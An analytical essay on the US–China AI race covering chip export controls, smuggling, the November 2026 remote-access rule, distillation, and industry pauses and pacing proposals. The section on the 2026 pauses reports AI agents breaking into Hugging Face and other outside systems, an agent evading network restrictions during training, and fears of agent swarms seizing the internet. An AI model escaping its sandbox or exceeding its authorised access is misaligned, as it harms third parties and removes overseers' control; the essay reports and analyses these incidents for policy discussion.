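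There is some direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and on about 8 per cent a year later. The study covers only one product, and it measures coding rather than whether researchers are finding better training methods. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the gains from using AI in research as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years.

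The evidence that automated research widens the lead is weaker still. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, but a chip shortage alone could explain that. The measured gap was still six to seven months in late 2026.

Even if automation eventually produces a long lead, the lead may still be short when the leader most wants to pause. Aschenbrenner's pause would come partway through an intelligence explosion, before the lead had much time to grow. The lead would grow fastest while the leader kept its automated researchers working at full speed, but Aschenbrenner thinks that is when continuing without a pause would be most dangerous.

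## Can export controls widen the lead?

New training methods spread between companies within months, but only a few factories can make advanced chips, so a government that controls the chip supply can slow a rival in a way that secrecy about methods cannot. Tarun Chhabra, head of national security at Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that China has a strong pool of AI researchers and in 2024 added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). In his view, China lags seriously only in compute. Anthropic campaigns for tighter controls.

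### Chips, machines and repairs

A company that wants to sell a controlled item to China needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. BIS judges chips largely by their total processing performance, which combines the number of calculations a chip does per second with the precision of each one. The rules also apply to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Without that provision, the controls would achieve little, because Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, has most of its chips made at TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

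Chhabra attributes China's chip shortage to a lack of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, without which Chinese factories struggle to make 7-nanometre or more advanced chips in large numbers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to keep them from China. Chinese factories instead use older deep ultraviolet machines, which have to print the finest circuits in several passes. That takes longer and spoils more chips. China also cannot yet mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

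Anthropic wants tighter export limits on older lithography machines and on their servicing. These machines need spare parts and regular maintenance by the manufacturer's engineers, so a ban on servicing would reduce output even at factories that China has already equipped.

A ban on selling chips to China works quickly, because a Chinese company that planned to buy them this year has to train with fewer. But if China can still buy chipmaking machines, its factories will gradually replace the missing chips, and the ban will matter less each year. A ban on the machines takes longer to work, but it limits how many chips China can make until it has good machines of its own. The United States depends on its allies for a machine ban because they make some of the equipment.

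### From the H800 to the H200

The first broad controls on AI chips, introduced in October 2022, restricted chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with similar processing power but slower connections, and sold it legally in China. DeepSeek used H800s to train the model it built R1 on.

The government revised the limits in October 2023 to cover the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much less processing power but plenty of fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20 by requiring a licence, and in July it said it would allow them again.

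The US government gave up an attempt to control chips worldwide. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to American chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

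In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much better chip for training, to approved Chinese customers. A few days earlier, Chhabra had urged the administration to resist pressure to allow such sales. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then.

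The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation in its third quarter. At a rough price of $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. Sales were this low partly because Beijing resisted them. Nvidia said in an August filing that the Chinese government was restricting purchases, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026).

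On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments, but it gave no reason. US policy still allows the shipments under licence with a 25 per cent tariff, so they could resume. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also told lawmakers two weeks after the announcement that some sales to China should continue. Nvidia's two newer chip generations, Blackwell and Rubin, remain off limits.

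### Are Chinese companies short of compute?

Anthropic reports that leaders of top Chinese AI companies name compute as a chief constraint and blame export controls for it. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of access to American chips "huge, really huge". Chhabra noted that Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China had to "face up to the gap" in key AI technologies.

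Executives may exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weak model or win more government support, but their complaints are more believable because they contradict Chinese officials and state media, who insist that the controls are futile.

Production estimates vary widely but support the same conclusion. Anthropic cites an analysis of company product plans which forecast that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would produce 4 per cent as much processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. These are forecasts, and Anthropic's text does not name the analysis, so they need checking against other evidence.

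Drawing on statements by Commerce Department officials in June 2025, Chhabra testified that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. Multiplied together, these figures suggest a 400-fold gap, far larger than the 25-fold gap that a 4 per cent share implies.

The smaller gap looks closer to the truth for 2026. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026) says that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of the year. The article gives no source for this figure, and its author, a former congressman who opposes new controls, has a reason to prefer a high one. At that rate Huawei would ship more than a million chips in a year, and the US would need over 100 million to have a hundred times as many, far more than the industry makes. If each American chip were four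 times as good, a 25-fold gap in total performance would require only about 7 million.

Besides Huawei's chips, Chinese companies use chips from other Chinese makers, American chips they bought before the controls tightened, and chips they smuggle or rent. This may be why national comparisons show a smaller gap. Anthropic cites a study, again without naming it, that estimates an 11-fold American advantage if the United States strengthens its restrictions. Anthropic gives no year for the estimate. The figure is barely above the tenfold advantage that Astral Codex Ten estimated in November 2025 without assuming tighter rules, so the two estimates probably count compute differently.

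### How the chips still get through

Smuggling is large enough to affect these estimates. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. If the charges are true, this operation alone was worth about as much as Nvidia's licensed sales of H200-generation products in a quarter. wallstreet-online's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* describes an indictment in which smugglers used a crude method to hide that servers were gone, moving the serial-number labels onto dummy servers with hair dryers.

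Finished models also show signs of smuggled or rented chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study of the published parameters of leading Chinese open-weight models. The researchers found numerical patterns suggesting that developers had trained the models on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia has never had permission to sell in China. The patterns cannot show where the chips were. Huang acknowledged in December 2026 that smugglers were getting restricted chips into China, and he told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

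Renting chips was easier than smuggling them and, until recently, seemed legal. A BIS rule of October 2023 barred companies from exporting advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not clearly bar a data-centre operator in Malaysia from buying the chips for itself and renting them to a Chinese customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia.

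In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to close this gap. The Senate had not passed it by May, and in mid-November WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) still described it as proposed. If it does not become law before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

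Without waiting for the Senate, BIS issued a rule that requires a licence for advanced chips when the supplier knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance at one data centre or several linked ones, which equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By May, the Commerce Department had approved direct sales of more than a thousand times that many chips to Chinese buyers.

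The rule also covers chips that data centres already own. Operators who were serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the customer is an American company that meets certain conditions.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". If Alibaba and ByteDance did train their best models abroad, the rule could affect the strongest Chinese developers more than anything since the controls began. A company could still rent small numbers of chips from many unconnected data centres, but these would be much less useful for training, when chips have to exchange data constantly. The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, may be a bigger weakness.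 The same chips can train a language model, so enforcement depends on knowing what a customer is running.

The rule may also be open to legal challenge. BIS now says that its 2023 rule always prohibited these rentals, but it had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. It had also supported the House bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers.

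The drafting of the rule revealed a dispute within the administration. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had accused the Commerce Department of holding up tougher controls. Trump defended the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying he was trying not to damage relations with China.

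Congress may go further. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes three measures in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act targets smuggling, the AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the MATCH Act would compel allies to stop selling chip-making equipment to China. Lau and colleagues describe a revised version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying the best chips or renting time on them abroad.

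Support for these measures grew after the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials suspected that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, was a Chinese agent. Huang later admitted to an affair with her but says he did not believe she was a spy. Beijing denies the allegation. BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its trade blacklist on 23 November. The bills were still pending in early December. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 per cent (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

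### Do controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that Chinese developers will depend on American technology if Nvidia can sell in China, but that a complete ban would give Huawei and other Chinese companies a protected market and a reason to improve. Nvidia would profit from the policy he recommends, and he has put the value of China's AI market at $50 billion.

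A former congressman argues in Townhall that chip controls are repeating a mistake he voted for in 1998, when Congress placed commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of those rules. He notes that Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 a year later.

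A larger market does help Huawei pay for research, but Beijing was already trying to replace foreign chips. Anthropic points out that China launched its Made in China 2025 plan and national chip investment fund years before the American controls. The H200 episode also counts against Huang's argument, because the Chinese government restricted purchases when Washington offered China better chips. It seems unwilling to let its companies depend on American chips even when they can buy them. The cloud executive Anthropic quotes also rejected the idea that importing American chips would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

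A ban on chip exports increases demand for Huawei's chips, but Huawei can meet that demand only if Chinese factories can make enough of them. If controls on chipmaking equipment are strict, much of the extra demand will go unmet, but if they are loose, the ban could help Huawei as Huang fears. Someone who accepts his argument about chips can therefore still support strict controls on equipment.

Amodei replies that China's chip-makers would not catch up until 2035 to 2040, well after the critical period that he expects by 2030. On his timeline for that period, his argument would hold even if China caught up five years before the earlier date, in 2030.

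The case for export controls is much weaker if AI takes longer. If the critical period comes in 2035, the controls might stop working just as they are needed. If it comes in 2040, China could have its own supply of advanced chips on either of Amodei's figures. In that case, the United States would have given up sales and influence in China without restricting China's compute during the critical period. Anyone who expects powerful AI in the 2040s has good reason to take Huang's objection seriously.

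The reply also assumes that little will depend on compute after the critical period, which is hard to accept if, as Anthropic believes, neither side will win for good. If the contest continues through the 2030s, a stronger Chinese chip industry would matter even if powerful AI had arrived on Amodei's schedule. China also does not have to match the United States to benefit from its own chips, because a country with a fifth of its rival's compute is far better placed than one with a twentieth.

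### Stopping distillation

Chip controls do not stop a Chinese company from distilling American models, which means training its own model on their outputs, and those outputs are harder to track than servers. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies whose majority owners were in China, wherever the companies were based. Chhabra said that no other frontier company had gone that far. A customer can still conceal its identity by using a false account or a middleman.

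By May 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill against distillation. Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that distilling a model through fraudulent accounts is illegal, and to make it easier for American companies to share information with each other and the government. Sharing could help because a distiller blocked by one company can move to another. Prosecution is less promising when the people responsible are in China, although the threat of sanctions might deter companies that want to sell abroad.

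Tighter chip controls would make distillation harder too, since a company still needs compute to train on the answers it collects. The November rule did nothing about distillation directly. It also removed the AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced controls on exporting certain models' trained parameters, but those would have done little to prevent distillation, which uses a model's answers, not its parameters.

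### What China can do in return

China can restrict materials that American industry needs. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that many saw the ban as retaliation for the Biden administration's new limits on chip technology.

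China has stronger leverage in rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets for products such as motors and missiles. In 2024 it refined 91 per cent of the world's supply of the rare earths used in magnets, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). China restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025 and extended the restrictions in October. The April measures followed Trump's global tariffs, so they are weaker evidence of how China reacts to chip controls.

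Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea that October, and China suspended many of its restrictions for a year. In November 2026 it extended the suspensions by only two months, until 10 January 2027 for the rare-earth measures and 27 January for the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. China can therefore restore the restrictions soon after the remote-access rule begins to affect its companies. Its foreign ministry has called that rule economic coercion and promised unspecified measures in response.

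Retaliation limits the controls mainly by making American leaders reluctant to impose them. A shortage of magnets could stop production lines within weeks, while a longer AI lead would take years to appear and would be hard for voters to notice. Chhabra warns of a deal in which America supplies advanced technology and China supplies licences to buy basic materials. He expects China to keep such a deal only until it can make the technology itself. New mines and refineries outside China would reduce the pressure, but they take years to build.

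### How many months could controls add?

The 11-fold compute advantage that Anthropic cites would by itself give a lead of about seven months, assuming a catch-up rate of 10 in the formula that relates compute to time. That is the same as the current lead and short of 12 to 24 months. Removing half of China's compute at once, perhaps by ending smuggling and overseas rentals, would add about two months.

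Controls can achieve more by slowing the growth of China's compute year after year. The table starts from a tenfold American advantage and assumes that American compute keeps growing fivefold a year and that the catch-up rate stays at 10.

| Yearly growth of China's compute | Lead at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold, as in America | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
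| 3-fold | 8 months | 10 months | 12 months | 14 months |
| 2-fold | 9 months | 13 months | 17 months | 20 months |

Huawei's reported shipments nearly doubled in a year, so the bottom row is roughly what would happen if Chinese companies had to rely on Chinese chips for all their growth. The middle row is more realistic, because new chips are more powerful than old ones and some smuggling will continue. In that row, controls that began to work properly at the end of 2026 would add about five months to the lead by the end of 2028, bringing it to a year. Ending distillation completely might add another three to five months, but the measures taken so far are unlikely to end it.

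Anthropic's lower target is therefore achievable by the end of 2028 if enforcement improves greatly. Its upper target would probably require both a near-total cut-off and an end to distillation. All these figures would be smaller if the catch-up rate were above 10 and larger if it were below.

The lead would stop growing once China's compute grew as fast as America's. That could happen because Chinese chip factories improved, though strict equipment controls might delay this into the 2030s. It could happen sooner if American growth slowed, since companies cannot keep multiplying their spending on chips and electricity indefinitely. The controls would have to stay in place until then, and American policy has rarely been steady for that long. In 2025 the Trump administration reversed its own ban on H20 chip exports to China after about three months.

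## Would a leader use its lead to slow down?

Better export controls might give the United States a lead of about a year by the end of 2028. Someone would then have to decide to give up part of that lead for safety, and no American company can decide for the others. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) gives Amodei's estimate that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, a six-week delay would use up at most a quarter of the country's lead, but it could use up half of a company's lead over its nearest American competitor.

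A company that pauses alone also loses more time than the world gains. Suppose company A is two months ahead of company B, also American, and stops for six months. B reaches A's level after two months and keeps going. The most advanced American AI is then delayed by only two months, and A ends up four months behind. If both companies stop for six months, the delay is the full six months and A keeps its lead. So A has good reason to want a joint pause but little reason to pause alone.

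Competing companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law, which is meant to stop companies from restricting competition. They would need either a government waiver or a law that slows them all. The US government therefore largely decides whether the country uses its lead to slow down.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards that the company needs at each level of AI capability. In the first version, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards could not keep up, whether or not it was ahead of its competitors. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

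The new condition fits the reasoning for a buffer, since a company without enough of a lead loses its place if it pauses. But it also makes a pause least likely when the race is close, even though a pause may be most needed then. And if American competitors count, Anthropic might have no significant lead even when the United States is two years ahead of China.

OpenAI's safety framework has a similar exception. When several companies make promises that depend on what the others do, one company that ignores the risks can release the rest from their promises.

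In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or even pausing AI development. According to Scientific American, the company said that the leading laboratories would all have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not think the call was genuine, because he believed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed.

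### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work that summer. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a test of their hacking skills. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the part of its reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. On 31 August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

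OpenAI stopped again in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got past network restrictions on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead connected this pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

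Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the August pauses to an open letter about pacing AI. One of them was Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who hoped that next time the companies would act before a loss-of-control event. The letter and the incidents came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

OpenAI and Anthropic were competing closely when they paused, so a company does not need a wide lead to stop for a few weeks. But both were repairing faults in their own systems, which they might have done for their own protection however close the race was. Stopping for months to study a danger that has not yet caused an incident would be a harder test of a company's willingness to slow down.

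Anthropic's next delay came closer to that. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said that no particular incident had prompted this. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

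The slowdown is still small. Anthropic has continued its smaller research projects, which Amodei expects will recover some of the lost time. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a year with a complete six-week stop would still produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate. In 2025, Amodei had talked of spending six months, about four times as long.

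The effect of the pauses on the companies' positions is not yet clear. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after it announced its first pause, and Rojas notes that both OpenAI and Google have kept up frequent releases. Anthropic has set no release date for the model it delayed, so any harm from the delay will not be visible for some time. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, 11 days after they began trading. The delay may not have caused the rise, but it clearly did not drive the shares down.

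### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was advancing drastically faster because it had begun to help build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

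The essay proposes three steps, which could overlap:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators such as METR lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
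3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, the second would include an antitrust waiver, and the third has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Amodei does not want China to overtake the United States during a slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backs better protection against theft to prevent this, along with the measures on chips and distillation that Anthropic already wanted. He argues that coordinated pacing would let the companies keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead. The claim about the companies is plausible if all the American ones slow down equally, but the claim about the United States depends on how much China slows down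 too.

The New Indian Express objects that the essay asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The United States could do both, if the lead is measured in months. If American companies delayed by six months, and Chinese companies were slowed by three because they had less to copy, the lead would shrink by three months. Two years of well-enforced export controls might restore those three months.

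The diplomacy is harder, because the controls that protect the lead give China a reason to distrust the offer. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI with technological barriers. The New Indian Express cites a game-theory model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. In one of the model's cases, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. According to the New Indian Express, the follower stops when it comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, but not when its chip supply is cut. Yet Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

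### How far has he moved?

In 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause, Amodei thought it made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying dangerous AI with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In early 2025, his *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* called export controls even more "existentially important" than a week earlier. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read Amodei's January 2026 essay as a commitment to keep racing.

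By September he wanted the whole American industry to slow down, and he wanted the law to bind companies that refused. This was a real change, though his view of China was much the same. His earlier plan was to use a lead over China to make time for caution, but it did not explain, as the September essay does, how competing American companies would all stop to use that time.

In the November sequel, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and people can build AI safely. A wide lead would address only the first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every country. If he would not, he would support only slowing down, even with a very long lead.

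### How others responded

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. The step Altman matched, admitting evaluators, slows a company the least. Even so, thezvi reports that the companies are withholding full employee-like access to protect their intellectual property.

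Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. A voluntary agreement would let a company like Meta catch up while others held back. Amodei had anticipated this problem. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes his view that regulation is the most effective way to pace AI because it covers companies that will not cooperate.

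President Trump rejected the idea. He called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that if China took the lead "nothing else would matter". But at the end of September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei welcomed it as similar to his first step, but it is voluntary, and auditors alone do not slow a company down.

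In November Amodei outlined a law that would slow AI companies down. It would block them from training or releasing models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match, and it would make them wait before using a new frontier model in research on the next one. Amodei recommends a wait of at least 60 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The difference gives a rough idea of how much less a company will do voluntarily than it thinks all companies should be required to do.

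Critics doubt that the leading company should set the pace. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote his first essay. The American Conservative argues that the rules would protect established companies from new ones, and questions the evaluators' independence because Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

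This suspicion is reasonable, because a limit that slows everyone equally keeps the leader in front. But it is a stronger argument for letting a public authority set the limits than for having no limits. Karpf himself thinks the present race for customers and investors is likely to lead to the worst outcomes.

### Race language and safety rules

Politicians and companies were using the race as an argument against regulation well before Trump answered Amodei. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". He defines it as the claim that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve. In February 2025 Vice President Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. A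 month later, OpenAI told the US government that China's Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that year, and supporters of the moratorium said America would otherwise lose to China.

Abiri identifies three assumptions behind the argument and rejects them all. The first is that a lead gained through speed will last. Against this, he cites the gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. The gap measured in months supports him better than those percentages do.

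The second assumption is that safety rules slow companies down a great deal. Abiri replies that good rules often help innovation, though he acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation. Astral Codex Ten's estimate that ordinary AI safety rules would cost little is more direct evidence. But neither point supports a pause or a 60-day wait, since those rules are meant to take time.

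The third assumption is that a country without safeguards is safer as long as it is ahead. Abiri thinks deregulation exposes the leader along with everyone else, first to cyberattacks and disinformation, later to engineered diseases, and eventually to AI that nobody controls.

If a leader always values another month of speed more than a safety rule, it won't slow down, however long its lead. Someone who reasons this way could apply David Sacks's remark that "every month counts" to a two-year lead as easily as to the present one. Abiri dates the spread of this argument to 2022, and people have continued to make it as the measured gap has grown and shrunk.

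Supporters of a wide lead can reply that a close race makes the argument against slowing down more persuasive. An official who blocks a two-month safety test when China is six months behind can point to a real loss. If China were three years behind, the same official would struggle to say what the country stood to lose. This reply is plausible, and it fits the models in which a leader with a larger gap chooses more safety. If so, a wide lead would remove the best excuse for opposing safety rules, but companies and politicians would still have their other motives, such as profit and military power.

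### What happened with the atomic bomb

The United States once kept working at full speed on a weapon after learning that its main rival was far behind. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the early Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first nuclear weapons with British help. In late 1944, an American intelligence team captured the papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg and learned that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb.

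Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory, left in December 1944 because his reason for being there no longer applied. Almost everyone else stayed. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to speed up than between Germany's surrender in May 1945 and the first use of the bomb in August.

By then the United States had other reasons to build the bomb. The war with Japan continued, and American officials had discussed a Japanese target as early as May 1943. *The Atomic Bombings Reconsidered* (1995), by the historian Barton Bernstein, argues that Roosevelt's advisers, and later Truman's, had long assumed they would use the bomb and saw no reason to reconsider. A government that builds AI to stay ahead of China could likewise find other reasons to move fast.

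The United States then had the only atomic bombs for four years. In *The Winning Weapon* (1980), the historian Gregg Herken describes how some officials expected this monopoly to last much longer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as much as 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed the United States and Britain controlled most of the world's good uranium ore. The Soviet Union found enough ore in its own territory and in Eastern Europe, and it tested a bomb in August 1949. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union only a year or two.

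American leaders did use their atomic monopoly to bargain. In June 1946 they offered to give up their bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific the next month, while the talks continued. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, the American stockpile grew from nine bombs in mid-1946 to 50 in mid-1948. It grew slowly at first, but mainly because of staff losses and production problems.

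The nearest thing to a plan for using the lead to slow down came just after the US atomic monopoly ended. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Oppenheimer advised against rushing to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Most of its members argued that even if the Soviet Union built one, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate response. Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead. Herbert York, who had directed a US weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Advisors* (1976) that the country could have waited at little risk.

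The comparison with AI is imperfect, however, because an atomic bomb endangers its owner mainly through what people decide to do with it. The Manhattan Project's scientists worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they could calculate that it would not. AI developers have no comparable way to rule out loss of control. A president who took that danger seriously would have a selfish reason to slow down that Truman lacked.

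Truman could have slowed work on nuclear weapons with an order, because the government owned the laboratories and bombs had no commercial market. A president who wanted to slow AI today would have to restrain several private companies whose income depends on new models.

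## Does seeking dominance make the race more dangerous?

A leader that keeps going at full speed wastes its lead. Critics of the wide-lead strategy also worry that China will respond to an American attempt at dominance in a way that could leave the United States less safe than if it had never tried.

### Can anyone win?

The physicist Max Tegmark calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" in his October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars: The AGI Entente Delusion*. He thinks both sides will lose massively if either one reaches AGI, unlike in an ordinary arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser.

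Tegmark's reason is that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. Most work on alignment, he writes, has trained language models not to say harmful things, which may leave their goals unchanged. He also expects the first AGI to combine a language model with long-term memory, databases and other tools, and he considers research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive. If the democracies scale up quickly, as Amodei's entente strategy requires, Tegmark thinks that China is almost certain to do the same and that both sides will cut corners on safety.

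Tegmark points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner also believe AI could take over, and differ from him only in expecting to keep control. He challenges anyone who shares that confidence to publish a plan. He doesn't accept commercial secrecy as an excuse, because a company that lost the race would be much better off if the winner knew how to control its AI.

Supporters of a wide lead reply that it would give researchers time to solve this problem. But Tegmark would wait a couple of decades for a solution if necessary, far longer than any lead is likely to last.

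The rival's AI could escape control too, so any solution would also have to reach the rival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the leader should give its safety methods away, because no state gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A leader could do the same with alignment methods, provided those methods did not also make the rival's AI more capable.

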